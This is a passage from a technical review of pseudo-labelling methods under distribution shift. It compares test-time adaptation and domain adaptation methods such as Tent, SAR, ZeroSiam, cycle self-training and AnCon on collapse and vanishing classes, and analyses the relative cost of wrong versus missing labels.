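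They also reported that adaptation failed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a standard ResNet-50 gets them wrong. Adaptation raised that network's accuracy on them from 0% to 0.13%, when guessing would give 0.1%.

Rusak and colleagues studied fixed shifts, and ImageNet-C has the same number of images in each class. *Tent* had argued that entropy minimisation, unlike adaptation through an auxiliary task, didn't need limits on its updates. Niu and colleagues later used the same corrupted images but presented them in class order, one at a time, or with all 15 types of corruption mixed together. A ResNet-50 that got 18.0% of the images right without adaptation fell to 2.1% when Tent adapted it on images in class order, and to 0.1% with batches of one.

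Much of that damage came from batch normalisation, the usual normalisation layer in a ResNet-50. It computes each feature's mean and spread across the current batch. If the batch contains only dogs, the layer subtracts whatever dogs have in common, and a batch of one gives no useful estimate of the spread. Group normalisation avoids this by using statistics within each image, but a network that uses it can still collapse. Niu and colleagues found that, with heavy noise and well-mixed batches, Tent improved the network with batch normalisation and harmed the one with group normalisation. This is probably because subtracting the batch mean also removes changes common to all images, including some of the corruption.

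The early results therefore remain valid for the conditions tested. They show that a high error rate alone doesn't cause collapse, but not that entropy minimisation is safe on every data stream.

### What the remedies change

Niu and colleagues noticed that the gradients of a collapsing network first become very large and then shrink almost to zero. Images with large gradients often have high entropy, so their original method, SAR, drops every image whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum. Before each update, SAR also finds the small change to the weights that would raise the entropy most, and it uses the gradient from that point. This steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where a bad update from the remaining images does less harm. If the average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse, SAR restores the original weights.

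Dropping uncertain images can make a skew towards one class worse. In the worked example, the "normal" group has an entropy of 0.61 and the "tumour" group 0.67. A cut-off of 0.65 would remove every "tumour" label and leave only images that train the model to predict "normal". A collapse also makes wrong predictions confident, so the cut-off doesn't remove them.

DSBR, from Nielen and colleagues, keeps all the images but weights them differently. It divides each image's entropy loss by K × P, where K is the number of classes and P is the share of recent predictions that went to the image's predicted class. With an 85% to 15% split, each "normal" image gets a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" image 3.33, so the two groups have equal total weight. In the worked example, this cuts the push towards "normal" from 0.137 to 0.040. The rest of the push remains because the model is more confident in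 its "normal" predictions, which the weights don't correct.

Reweighting was enough on the tissue images, where a ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all pairs of hospitals, was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with DSBR. Tent improved accuracy on some pairs but lowered it to about 50% on many others. DSBR changes only the weights in the loss, so its success is the best evidence that prediction bias helps to cause collapse rather than merely accompanying it. However, on brain scans with three classes of tumour, DSBR lowered one network's accuracy from 37.2% to 36.5%.

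Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, change the network instead. They send each image's features to the classifier twice, once directly and once through a small extra layer called a predictor, which at first leaves the features unchanged. The loss is

entropy of the predictor's output + difference between the two outputs

and the method treats the direct output as a fixed target when it computes the gradient. Pushing every image towards one class is an easy pattern to learn, so the small predictor learns it quickly. Its output then differs from the direct output, and the second term penalises the difference.

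Chen and colleagues' claim that this rules out collapse as a minimum of the loss seems too strong. If both outputs gave one class near-total certainty for every image, the entropy and the difference would both be close to zero. The protection must come from how training proceeds, and their experiments support this weaker claim. On a vision transformer with images in class order, Tent reached 47.3% accuracy and ZeroSiam 64.1%. Replacing the learned predictor with a fixed random one still gave 60.7%, so most of the benefit came from making the two paths different.

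*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces SCALAR, a method that adjusts the pseudo-labels themselves. SCALAR stores the teacher's predictions for the last 1,024 images in a table with one row per image and one column per class. It rescales each column so that the class gets a chosen share of the total, which by default is equal for every class. It then rescales each row so that the image's probabilities add up to one again. After SCALAR repeats these two steps several times, the adjusted rows for the newest images become their soft labels.

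Applying this to the worked example, without the method's sharpening step, changes the 0.7 to 0.54 and the 0.4 to 0.25. The first group is still labelled "normal", but only narrowly, and the second group's "tumour" label becomes much firmer. The labels now average 0.5 while the predictions still average 0.655, so training lowers the bias towards "normal".

### Class order, mixed shifts and batches of one

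The table gives accuracy in percent on the most severe level of ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. Chen and colleagues ran the methods in the first four rows, and Nielen and colleagues ran those in the last three. In the runs by Nielen and colleagues, the unadapted network scored 31.4%. ROID, from another group, blends the adapted weights with the original ones and favours images that make the predictions more diverse. The two DSBR rows differ in how slowly the method updates its estimate of the predicted class shares.

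| Method | Shuffled | Class order | Mixed corruptions | Batches of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 25.0 | 22.0 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| SAR | 34.7 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 34.4 |
| ZeroSiam | 48.6 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 51.8 |
| DSBR, slow estimate | 49.7 | 46.8 | 43.0 | 41.6 |
| DSBR, fast estimate | 48.8 | 38.2 | 41.4 | 38.3 |
| ROID | 46.8 | 2.7 | 37.6 | 0.1 |

DSBR depends on its estimate of the predicted class shares. When images arrive in class order, an estimate that updates quickly mostly reflects the current class, and DSBR then gives that class too little weight. With batches of one and no memory of earlier batches, the current image's class always has a share of 100%, and DSBR reduces to Tent. The harm was clearer with a vision transformer. On images in class order, DSBR with the fast estimate reached 42.2%, compared with 53.0% for plain Tent.

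SAR still fails in some cases that its averages don't show. With batches of one, its accuracy on foggy images was 25.7%, compared with 33.6% for the unadapted network and 1.4% for Tent. On images with elastic distortion, sorted by class, its accuracy was 7.1%, compared with 18.7% for the unadapted network. Niu and colleagues also ran SAR on all the corruptions in succession without resetting it, again with the images sorted by class, and its average accuracy fell to 27.4%, below that of the unadapted network. In the same test, DeYO and ReCAP, two newer methods that select images more carefully, fell to almost zero on some corruptions.

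SAR², a later method from the same researchers, reached 49.3%. It stores an average feature vector for each predicted class and adds two penalties based on those averages. The first applies when the classifier favours one class if given the mean of the averages, and the second when different features carry much the same information. Niu and colleagues found that each penalty helped on its own and that using both helped more.

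Results for the same method can vary greatly between papers, probably because the settings differ. Nielen and colleagues measured 2.7% accuracy for ROID on images in class order, whereas Niu and colleagues measured 39.5% with the same type of network and benchmark. On a vision transformer, Nielen and colleagues measured the higher accuracy, 86.4% compared with 54.8%. Small gaps between methods in different papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, but a fall to 0.1% does show that a method can fail badly under plausible settings.

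Chen and colleagues also tested adaptation when every pseudo-label was wrong at the start. For each type of corruption, they adapted the network only on images that it initially misclassified, one at a time, then measured its accuracy on the whole set. Averaged over five networks, accuracy was 29.0% without adaptation, 21.7% with Tent, 33.8% with SAR and 52.0% with ZeroSiam. Tent still helped in some cases. For example, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy on blurred images from 28.4% to 42.9%.

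This seems to conflict with the result on ImageNet-A, where self-training from only wrong labels did not help. One difference is that Rusak and colleagues measured accuracy on the misclassified images alone. The kind of error probably matters too. Blur or noise changes all images in a similar way, so adjusting a few scales and shifts can undo part of it, and training can find that adjustment even when the labels are wrong. The photographs in ImageNet-A are difficult for many unrelated reasons, and no shared adjustment would fix them.

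### When the classes really are unequal

Balancing the labels assumes that the classes are equally common. The hospital test can't reveal this problem, because tumours made up half its images. Suppose tumours appear in 2% of the images from a screening programme and the classifier gets every image right. Giving "tumour" half of the total label weight would then put at least 48% of the weight on the wrong class. DSBR is milder because it doesn't alter the labels, but it would count each image labelled "tumour", including any false alarms, 49 times as much as one labelled "normal".

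In binary segmentation, a model labels each pixel of an image as object or background, and the background often covers most of the image. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) reports that entropy minimisation amplifies the dominant class in this task too and can drive the outline of the object towards a degenerate result. The same feedback can therefore start even when the model correctly assigns most pixels to one class.

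Amar and Lindenbaum tested the objection on streams built from ImageNet-C, in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images and the dominant classes changed with each new corruption. Without SCALAR, their teacher–student model had an average error of 86.8% at the fastest setting and collapsed in two of three runs. With SCALAR and equal target shares, which were badly wrong for this stream, the error was 48.1% and no run collapsed. With the true shares as the target, the error was only slightly lower, at 46.1%.

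Equal shares did harm when the model wasn't at risk of collapse, raising the error from 47.5% to 49.1% at the slowest setting. The harm was greater when 950 classes were missing. Amar and Lindenbaum ran EATA, which adapts only on images with confident and varied predictions, five times through a stream with just 50 classes. The table gives its error in percent on the first and last pass.

| Setting | Pass | EATA alone | With equal shares | With true shares |
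|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious updates | 1 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| Cautious updates | 5 | 44.2 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| Aggressive updates | 1 | 70.7 | 50.0 | 54.6 |
| Aggressive updates | 5 | 76.9 | 52.9 | 37.3 |

With cautious updates, EATA learned to concentrate on the classes that were present, and equal shares hindered this. With aggressive updates, EATA on its own collapsed in one of two runs. Equal shares prevented the collapse but also stopped the model from improving. With the true shares, the model improved without collapsing.

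The value of this protection depends on how often such aggressive updates occur. With a ResNet-50, Tent collapsed in all three runs at the fastest setting, and SCALAR reduced its error from 95.9% to 69.8%. But that setting used a learning rate 600 times as high as the best one, at which SCALAR reduced the error only from 67.5% to 66.5%. The teacher–student result is harder to dismiss because its fastest setting used the same learning rate as the researchers' ordinary ImageNet-C test, though the teacher followed the student more quickly. An operator without labels also can't check which learning rate is best for a new stream.

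It would be better to estimate the true class shares, but the predictions available for that estimate have the same bias it is meant to correct. Kang and Guo's method, CAMA, adds a term that pulls the average prediction towards a reference distribution. When they used the model's own average prediction as the reference, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 68.0%. They then estimated the reference using only the order in which the model ranks the classes for each early image, and moved the estimate closer to equal shares. This gave 79.5%, almost the same as using the true distribution.

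This is weaker evidence than it appears, because CAMA's formula keeps the reference shares of any two classes within about 17% of each other, and the benchmark's classes are equally common. The test shows that a nearly equal target works when the true class shares are equal. For streams in which the classes are strongly correlated over time, CAMA needs a store of earlier images.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that, without true labels, a collapsed model and a stream dominated by a few classes can produce the same skewed predictions. It proposes triggering a reset when prediction bias rises above a moving average of past bias. It argues that a false alarm does little harm, because heavily skewed predictions produce biased updates whatever caused the skew. This makes it easier to decide when to reset, but doesn't determine whether the model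 has collapsed. A slow collapse could also raise the baseline along with the bias, which would delay the reset.

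## Domain adaptation where some classes vanish from the pseudo-labels

Classical domain adaptation keeps the labelled source data in training, which makes a full collapse less likely than in test-time adaptation. But some classes can still almost disappear from the pseudo-labels on the target data. In *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Wang and Long (2021) measured this on VisDA-2017, a benchmark with 12 object classes. Its source images are renderings of 3D models, and its target images are photographs.

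One experiment isolated the effect of the shift by training a ResNet-50 twice, first on 1,000 labelled photographs per class and then on 1,000 labelled renderings per class. Each model then labelled the same 12,000 new photographs, 1,000 from each of 12 classes. The first model's pseudo-labels had almost the same class frequencies as the true labels, but the second model rarely predicted four of the classes. Only the type of training image had changed, so the shift must have caused the skew. Five pairs of domains from Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, showed the same pattern.

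### A gap that training did not close

Liu and colleagues summarised the skew as the total variation distance between the true class frequencies and those of the pseudo-labels:

d = ½ Σ |cᵢ − c′ᵢ|

Here cᵢ is the share of images that belong to class i, and c′ᵢ is the share that the model assigns to it. Suppose 12 classes are equally common and the model never predicts three of them. The missing classes contribute 3/12 to the sum, and the surplus in the other classes contributes another 3/12. Halving the total gives a distance of 0.25.

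The error rate can't be lower than this distance. If 8% of the images are trucks but only 1% of the pseudo-labels are "truck", at least 7% of the images must be trucks with a wrong label. Adding up these shortfalls over all the under-predicted classes gives the total variation distance. A small distance doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that labels every car "bus" and every bus "car" has a distance of zero if the two classes are equally common.

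They then ran standard self-training on the full benchmark, using both the true source labels and the target pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels' error rate kept falling, but the distance stayed at about 0.26, so accuracy couldn't exceed about 74% unless the class frequencies changed. Self-training corrected some errors without restoring the under-predicted classes to their true frequencies. The source labels may have kept the distance from growing.

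### What a confidence threshold can sort

A confidence threshold helps only as far as confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. The AUC is a common measure of this separation. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of right labels kept against the share of wrong labels kept as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

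Liu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 without a shift and 0.78 with one. An AUC of 0.89 is typical of a good classifier on familiar data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports 0.92 for a network tested on unshifted CIFAR-10 images.

The drop in AUC to 0.78 can let through many more wrong labels. Suppose the scores of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold keeps half of the right labels. It then also keeps about 4% of the wrong labels at an AUC of 0.89, but 14% at 0.78. If 90% of the labels were right before filtering and the AUC was 0.89, about 1% of the kept labels are wrong. If only 60% were right and the AUC was 0.78, about 15% are wrong. The lower starting accuracy alone would have raised this noise rate to 5%, and the lower AUC accounts for the rest.

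The AUC also pools all the classes, so it can be high even when one class loses all its labels. The table gives an invented example with 100 cars, 100 buses and 100 trucks.

| Images | Pseudo-label | Confidence | Result at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars | car | 0.97 | kept, right |
| 70 buses | bus | 0.95 | kept, right |
| 30 buses | car | 0.60 | discarded, wrong |
| 60 trucks | car | 0.93 | kept, wrong |
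| 40 trucks | truck | 0.70 | discarded, right |

The AUC here is 0.87, and the threshold raises precision from 70% to 74% while keeping 77% of the labels. But it discards every "truck" label and keeps all 60 trucks mislabelled as "car", so both the noise and the lost coverage affect trucks.

No single threshold removes the 60 wrong "car" labels and keeps the 40 right "truck" labels. Raising the threshold to 0.94 would increase precision to 100% but still leave no "truck" labels. Lowering it to 0.65 would restore the right "truck" labels but also keep the wrong "car" labels. If the model had labelled every truck "car", no threshold could bring the class back, because a threshold only removes labels.

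### Cycle self-training

Liu and colleagues' alternative, cycle self-training, tests the pseudo-labels on the source data, where the true labels are known. The network has a shared part that turns images into features and a linear classifier on top, called the source head. Each round has four steps:

1. The source head assigns pseudo-labels to a batch of target images.
2. The algorithm fits a second linear classifier, the target head, to those pseudo-labels.
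3. It runs the target head on source images and measures the loss against their true labels.
4. It updates the shared features to reduce this loss together with the source head's own loss on the source data. It also updates the source head.

In step 4, the algorithm must compute how the target head would change if the features changed. It fits the target head by least squares, which has an exact formula, so it can differentiate through the fit. This makes the method about as fast as training two heads side by side.

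The reasoning is that a head trained on wrong pseudo-labels should do badly on source images. Liu and colleagues prove this for a small example in which standard self-training usually fails. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the correct output is x₁² − x₂². In the source data, x₃ and all later numbers equal x₂ up to sign, so x₁² − x₃² fits just as well. In the target data they equal x₁ up to sign, so a model using that rule collapses and outputs 0 for every input, although half of the true outputs are not 0. Standard self-training then trains on those zeros and keeps the rule. It succeeds only if the source model happened to use x₂, one of d − 1 equally good candidates.

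Cycle self-training avoids the wrong rule. A target head trained only on zeros also outputs 0 on the source data, where 18% of the true outputs are not 0. The wrong rule therefore has a positive loss, while the right rule has a loss of zero.

The proof identifies the best solution but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it, which may be harder if a class has vanished completely. If no image in a batch has the label "truck", the least-squares target head gives "truck" a score of 0 for any features. The "truck" score then provides no gradient, and the only signal comes from source trucks that the target head assigns to other classes. The method may therefore need each class to keep at least a few pseudo-labels. In the VisDA experiment, the four weak classes were rare but not absent.

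The method also replaces ordinary entropy with Tsallis entropy,

S = (1 − Σ pᵢ^α) / (α − 1)

which approaches ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is 1 − Σ pᵢ². With two classes and a top probability of 0.6, minimising either version pushes the top logit up by almost the same amount, about 0.10. At 0.99, the push is 0.045 with ordinary entropy and 0.019 with α = 2. A higher α thus puts less pressure on predictions that are already confident, which leaves wrong ones easier to correct. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm tries 11 values of α from 1 to 2. It chooses the one whose pseudo-labels produce the best target head, again judged on the source data.

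The table shows accuracy on VisDA with a ResNet-50. FixMatch is a standard self-training method that uses a fixed confidence threshold. It labels lightly altered images and trains on heavily altered copies of the same images.

| Method | Accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 64.9% | 0.26 |
| FixMatch with Tsallis entropy | 73.4% | 0.18 |
| Cycle without an entropy term | 70.1% | 0.16 |
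| Cycle with ordinary entropy | 74.5% | 0.20 |
| Cycle with Tsallis entropy | 77.5% | 0.12 |

Adding Tsallis entropy to FixMatch improved accuracy more than adding the cycle did, but the cycle restored the class frequencies slightly more. Adding ordinary entropy to the cycle raised accuracy by 4.4 points but also made the class frequencies more skewed. A model can therefore become more accurate overall while predicting its weak classes less often.

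The lead over methods outside self-training was smaller. MDD, which trains the network to give source and target images similar features, reached 74.6%, and a variant that also handles unequal classes reached 75.8%.

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the target error under more general conditions. The bound assumes that each class is as common in the target data as in the source data, and that a class's source and target images lie close enough together for a classifier to transfer between them. The method also needs the source data.

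### Anchored confidence

*Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) introduces AnCon, a method that doesn't need source data. AnCon compares each new pseudo-label with the model's earlier confident predictions for the same image.

In each round, the algorithm updates a moving average of the model's confidence across all images. If its confidence in an image is above that average, it records one vote for the predicted class. The training label is then

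(1 − λ) × current hard label + λ × votes so far

with λ = 0.3. In the theory, the votes are scaled to add up to one, so the current label always keeps at least 0.7 of the weight and the history can only soften it. In the experiments, Joo and Klabjan left the votes unscaled. Three earlier votes for "truck" then have a weight of 0.9, enough to outweigh a current label of "car" at 0.7.

A moving-average threshold matters because confidence rises during self-training. A fixed threshold of 0.95 might admit almost nothing in early rounds and almost everything later. Each vote counts equally because, if votes were weighted by the model's probabilities, this rise in confidence would make recent predictions dominate. In tests on four pairs of Office-Home domains, equal votes worked better than several more elaborate weightings.

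Joo and Klabjan prove that the class with the most votes is increasingly likely to be right as votes accumulate. If an image has Q votes and each is right with average probability p̄ above one half, the probability that the winner is wrong is at most

exp( −(Q/2) × (2p̄ − 1 − log 2p̄) )

With p̄ = 0.7 and 100 votes, this is about 4%. The theorem assumes that whether the model is right about an image in one round is independent of earlier rounds. This is implausible in self-training, where each model learns from the previous one's labels. If the model confidently labels a truck as a car in every round, p̄ is zero and voting keeps the wrong label. AnCon should therefore help most with images whose labels change from round to round.

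The results on VisDA fit this. The table shows a ResNet-101's percentage accuracy on three classes and its average over all 12. Early-learning regularisation is an older method that penalises departures from the average of all past predictions, confident or not.

| Method | Knife | Skateboard | Truck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 5.8 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 38.7 |
| Self-training | 99.2 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 67.8 |
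| Early-learning regularisation | 98.7 | 39.1 | 0.4 | 71.9 |
| AnCon | 85.9 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 71.1 |

Self-training almost doubled the average accuracy, but the model stopped recognising trucks entirely. Starting accuracy didn't determine which class would vanish, since the model recognised even fewer knives than trucks before adaptation. What a class gets mistaken for probably matters more. Trucks resemble cars and buses, so the model can confidently mislabel them as one or the other.

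AnCon recovered some trucks and many skateboards but lost some knives, and its average was slightly below that of early-learning regularisation. Joo and Klabjan tuned that method's strength separately for each data set but used one setting for AnCon throughout.

They also tested generalised cross-entropy, the noise-tolerant loss that had worked well for Rusak and colleagues on corrupted images. Accuracy on bicycles was 53.2% with ordinary self-training but fell to zero with this loss. The loss gives uncertain images less weight, so it probably acts like a soft confidence threshold and weakens training on classes with uncertain labels. Adding AnCon raised bicycle accuracy to 24.0%.

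On ImageNet-C, AnCon helped most under the heaviest corruption. The unadapted model got 2.3% of images right, averaged over three types of severe noise. Self-training reduced this to 1.0%, early-learning regularisation raised it to 12.7%, and AnCon raised it to 25.0%. The theorem probably can't explain the early part of AnCon's gain, because most of the model's confident predictions must have been wrong at first.

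The benefit also depended on the starting model. When Joo and Klabjan started from models already trained to align source and target features, ordinary self-training lowered average accuracy on Office-Home from 68.4% to 67.2% for one model and from 69.2% to 67.3% for the other. AnCon left the first model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the second's to 68.3%.

### Calibration and label selection since 2025

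Fixed thresholds are still in use. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that discards every target image whose confidence is below a threshold in each cycle. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) notes that the practice works empirically but has only a heuristic justification.

One possible fix is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, 90% of the predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right. On Office-Home, AnCon reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 23 points to 20. A survey of object detection under shift, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), reports that no standard adaptation method optimises accuracy and calibration together. Common calibration methods need labelled target images, which aren't available in unsupervised adaptation.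 Other methods use labelled source images to approximate the target data, but *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that accuracy usually remains higher on the source data even after adaptation.

Even good calibration wouldn't bring back vanished classes. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, divides all the logits by the same number, so an image's top class never changes. If the model labelled a truck "car", scaling could lower its confidence, but the label would still be "car".

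Several researchers have looked for a better signal than confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests whether a prediction is more likely to be right if it stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On ordinary images, this stability was worse than confidence at separating right from wrong predictions. It added information under artificial noise, but not under other types of shift. On retinal scans, many wrong predictions were stable, which can happen when errors are systematic.

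ALPHA, the method in *Prototype-Guided Pseudo-Labeling with Neighborhood-Aware Consistency for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Ali, Arora and Khan, 2025), accepts a pseudo-label if the image is closer in feature space to the average image with that label than to a sample of images with other labels. On satellite photographs, this selected labels better than a 0.95 threshold. But ALPHA computes the averages from the pseudo-labels, so a vanished class has none. It relabels the rejected images by comparing them with written descriptions of each class, which could in principle bring back a missing class because the descriptions don't depend on any image currently having the label.

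A method can also select images from each class separately. Yan and Wang (2026), in *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, rank the images within each predicted class by the gap between each image's two highest logits. They train on the top K from each class and increase K over time. If ranking by this gap put the 300 vehicles in the earlier table in the same order as ranking by confidence, a K of 40 would select 40 cars, 40 buses and 40 trucks, all correctly labelled. If the model predicts a class for fewer than K images, the method takes all of them, so a class with no pseudo-labels stays missing.

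*When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) instead changes the threshold for each class, lowering it for classes the model has learned poorly and raising it for classes the model predicts too often. In the vehicle example, a threshold of 0.65 for "truck" and 0.94 for "car" would keep every right label and no wrong ones, while either change alone would fix only half the problem. The paper found a similar pattern in image segmentation, where each adjustment alone gave a recall of about 77% on rare classes and the two together gave 86%. But to tell which classes the model predicts too often, the method uses class frequencies from labelled images, which may not match those of the target data.

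*A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tracks the model's average confidence in each class, so it doesn't rely on known class frequencies. Before assigning labels, it raises the scores of low-confidence classes and lowers those of overconfident ones. Unlike a threshold, this adjustment can change a label from "car" to "truck".

A few true target labels would show which classes are missing, but training on those labels may help more than using them to adjust thresholds. In *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) labelled a random 5% of the target images for four methods that adapt object detectors to fog. Adding those images to the training data raised the detection score by 4.7 to 8.3 points out of 100. Also using the labels to set a separate threshold for each class added another 3.7 points for one method and 0.9 for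 another, but slightly lowered the scores of the other two.

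## What a wrong label costs compared with a missing one

A confidence threshold exchanges wrong labels for missing ones, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each does. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of wrong labels on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave each of its 60,000 training labels an 80% chance of being changed to one of the nine other digits, chosen at random. They then trained a small network on 50,000 of the images and used the other 10,000 to tune the training settings. The network misread only 8.23% of new digits, but training on about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar result.

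About 12,000 of the 60,000 labels that Guan and colleagues use in their comparison were correct. If the 48,000 wrong labels had been missing, those 12,000 would have remained. Because the wrong labels were present and not marked as wrong, the whole set was worth only about a twelfth as much as the 12,000 correct labels alone.

### Measuring labels by their information

Guan and colleagues predicted this result from the mutual information between the labels and the truth, which is the amount by which seeing a label reduces uncertainty about the true class. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty beforehand is log 10, or 2.30. A correct label removes all of it. After a noisy label, the digit it names has a probability of 0.2 and each of the other nine has 0.8/9, or 0.089. The remaining uncertainty is

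−0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.089 = 2.26

so a noisy label removes only 0.044. On this measure, 60,000 noisy labels are worth 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or 1,148 correct ones. The prediction assumes that training makes good use of the information, which it evidently did here.

Missing labels remove information in proportion to their number, so if 80% of the labels are missing, 20% of the information is left. *Bipartite Bound Information Exists* (2026), a paper on information theory, proves this in a lemma for cases where whether a label is missing doesn't depend on its value. The difference between wrong and missing labels is smaller at lower rates. With ten classes, 22% of the information is left when half the labels are wrong, compared with 50% when half are missing. At a rate of 10%, the figures are 76% for wrong labels and 90% for missing ones.

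With two classes, a randomly wrong label does at least twice as much harm as a missing one. Suppose 20% of a data set's labels are missing at random, and each gap is filled by tossing a coin. Half of the guesses are right, so 10% of the labels end up wrong. Anyone who has the incomplete set can make the noisy set this way, so the noisy set can't be more useful. According to *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026), this kind of argument works only when at most 20% of the labels are missing.

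The true cost is higher than this. Suppose η is the share of wrong labels, and score each right label +1 and each wrong one −1. The average score is 1 − 2η, which is the strength of the signal in the labels. Random fluctuations in an average of n labels have a size of about 1/√n. To make a weaker signal stand out as clearly as before, the number of labels therefore has to grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2η)²

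Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, use a theorem by Angluin and Laird that contains the same factor, 1/(1 − 2η)². If a share m of the labels is missing instead, the factor is 1/(1 − m). The two factors are equal when m = 1 − (1 − 2η)². The table compares this rule with the coin argument and with Guan and colleagues' calculation for two equally common classes.

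| Wrong at random | Equivalent share missing, coin argument | 1/(1 − 2η)² rule | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 36% | 47% |
| 20% | 40% | 64% | 72% |
| 30% | 60% | 84% | 88% |

Angluin and Laird's theorem assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, whatever the input. It also assumes that the learner can find the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. The theorem gives a sufficient number of labels, so it doesn't by itself prove that the noise makes that many necessary.

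*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) shows how to compare any kind of random noise with randomly missing data. For two classes, labels with a random error rate of η keep at most (1 − 2η)² of the information the true labels carry about anything else. Labels with 10% random errors therefore never carry more information than correct labels with 36% missing at random, and they can carry less.

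Labels with random errors are worth much less when one class is very rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a tumour and 1% of the labels are wrong at random. There are about 100 false "tumour" labels for each true one, and the labels keep about 44% of their information. Deleting half of the labels instead would have kept 50%. *Comparison of Channels* (2016) proves, for any number of classes, that however few labels are wrong in one set and however many are missing from another, the incomplete set is more informative in some situation.

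### Systematic errors in a worked example

These calculations treat errors as random, so a learner can overcome them with enough data. Pseudo-label errors under distribution shift tend to be systematic, and a one-dimensional example shows how this changes the comparison.

Suppose class 0 is spread evenly between 0 and 4 on a line, and class 1 is spread evenly between 6 and 10. The old model puts its boundary at 7, so it labels every class 1 point between 6 and 7 as 0. A new model trains on the old model's labels. If a boundary can separate the two labels perfectly, the new model places it halfway between the nearest points with different labels.

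| Labels for class 1 | New boundary | Share of class 1 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Points from 6 to 7 labelled 0 | 7 | 25% |
| Points from 6 to 7 missing | 5.5 | 0% |
| Points from 6 to 8 missing | 6 | 0% |
| Points from 6 to 9 missing | 6.5 | 12.5% |
| All points missing | none | 100% |

A new model trained on the wrong labels copies the old boundary exactly, and more data from the same source would not correct it. Dropping the mislabeled points removes the error. Even dropping half of class 1 does no harm in this example, because the remaining half still shows which side of the gap the class is on. Dropping points starts to do harm when the remaining ones are far from the gap. If no class 1 points remain, nothing trains the new model to predict that class, which is worse than keeping the wrong labels.

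Random errors would do no damage here. If the same number of wrong labels were scattered evenly over class 1, a quarter of its points would have the label 0. A boundary between 4 and 6 would still match the most labels, because moving it into class 1 would mismatch three correct labels for every wrong one it matched.

A real filter has no access to the true labels, so it might drop every point within a certain distance of the old boundary, where the model is least confident. With a distance of 0.5, it drops the points from 6.5 to 7.5. This removes half of the wrong labels, but those from 6 to 6.5 remain, and the boundary stays at 7, the midpoint between 6.5 and 7.5. With a distance of 1, the filter removes all of the wrong labels, and the boundary moves to 6, which misclassifies no points. With a distance of 2, the boundary moves only to 6.5, and with a distance of 3, class 1 has no labels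 left.

Repeating the process can correct the error caused by a filter that is somewhat too strict. With a distance of 2, the second round moves the boundary from 6.5 to 6.25, and the third moves it to 6.125. As the boundary approaches 6, the share of class 1 that the model misses shrinks toward zero. The missing labels were lost only temporarily, because a better model could supply some of them in the next round. With the wrong labels left in, the boundary stays at 7 in every round.

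This advantage depends on the empty gap between the classes and on enough of class 1 lying beyond the old boundary. If the shift had moved the whole class below 7, all its labels would be wrong, and dropping them would leave class 1 with no labels. The advantage also depends on the training method treating a dropped point as unlabelled. In object detection, for example, training often treats the region of a missing box as background, so the missing label becomes a wrong one.

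### Varying the errors and the number of labels

In *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?*, Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues (2025) varied the error rate and the number of labels on the same task. Their model classified each signal as one of ten shapes, such as a straight line, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or a cubic function. It converted each signal into an input for a language model that stayed fixed during training. In one set of tests, they replaced some of the 9,000 correct labels with random wrong ones. In another, they kept every label correct but used fewer signals.

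They also trained the model on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024 that can read images. GPT-4o classified each signal from a plot as one of the ten shapes. Of its labels, 81.71% were correct, about the same precision as one of the sets with random errors.

| Training labels | Correct labels in the set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000, all correct | 9,000 | 99.92% |
| 9,000, 80% correct, random errors | 7,200 | 99.48% |
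| 9,000, 82% correct, GPT-4o's errors | about 7,350 | 93.12% |
| 90, all correct | 90 | 81.76% |
| 9,000, 40% correct, random errors | 3,600 | 47.20% |

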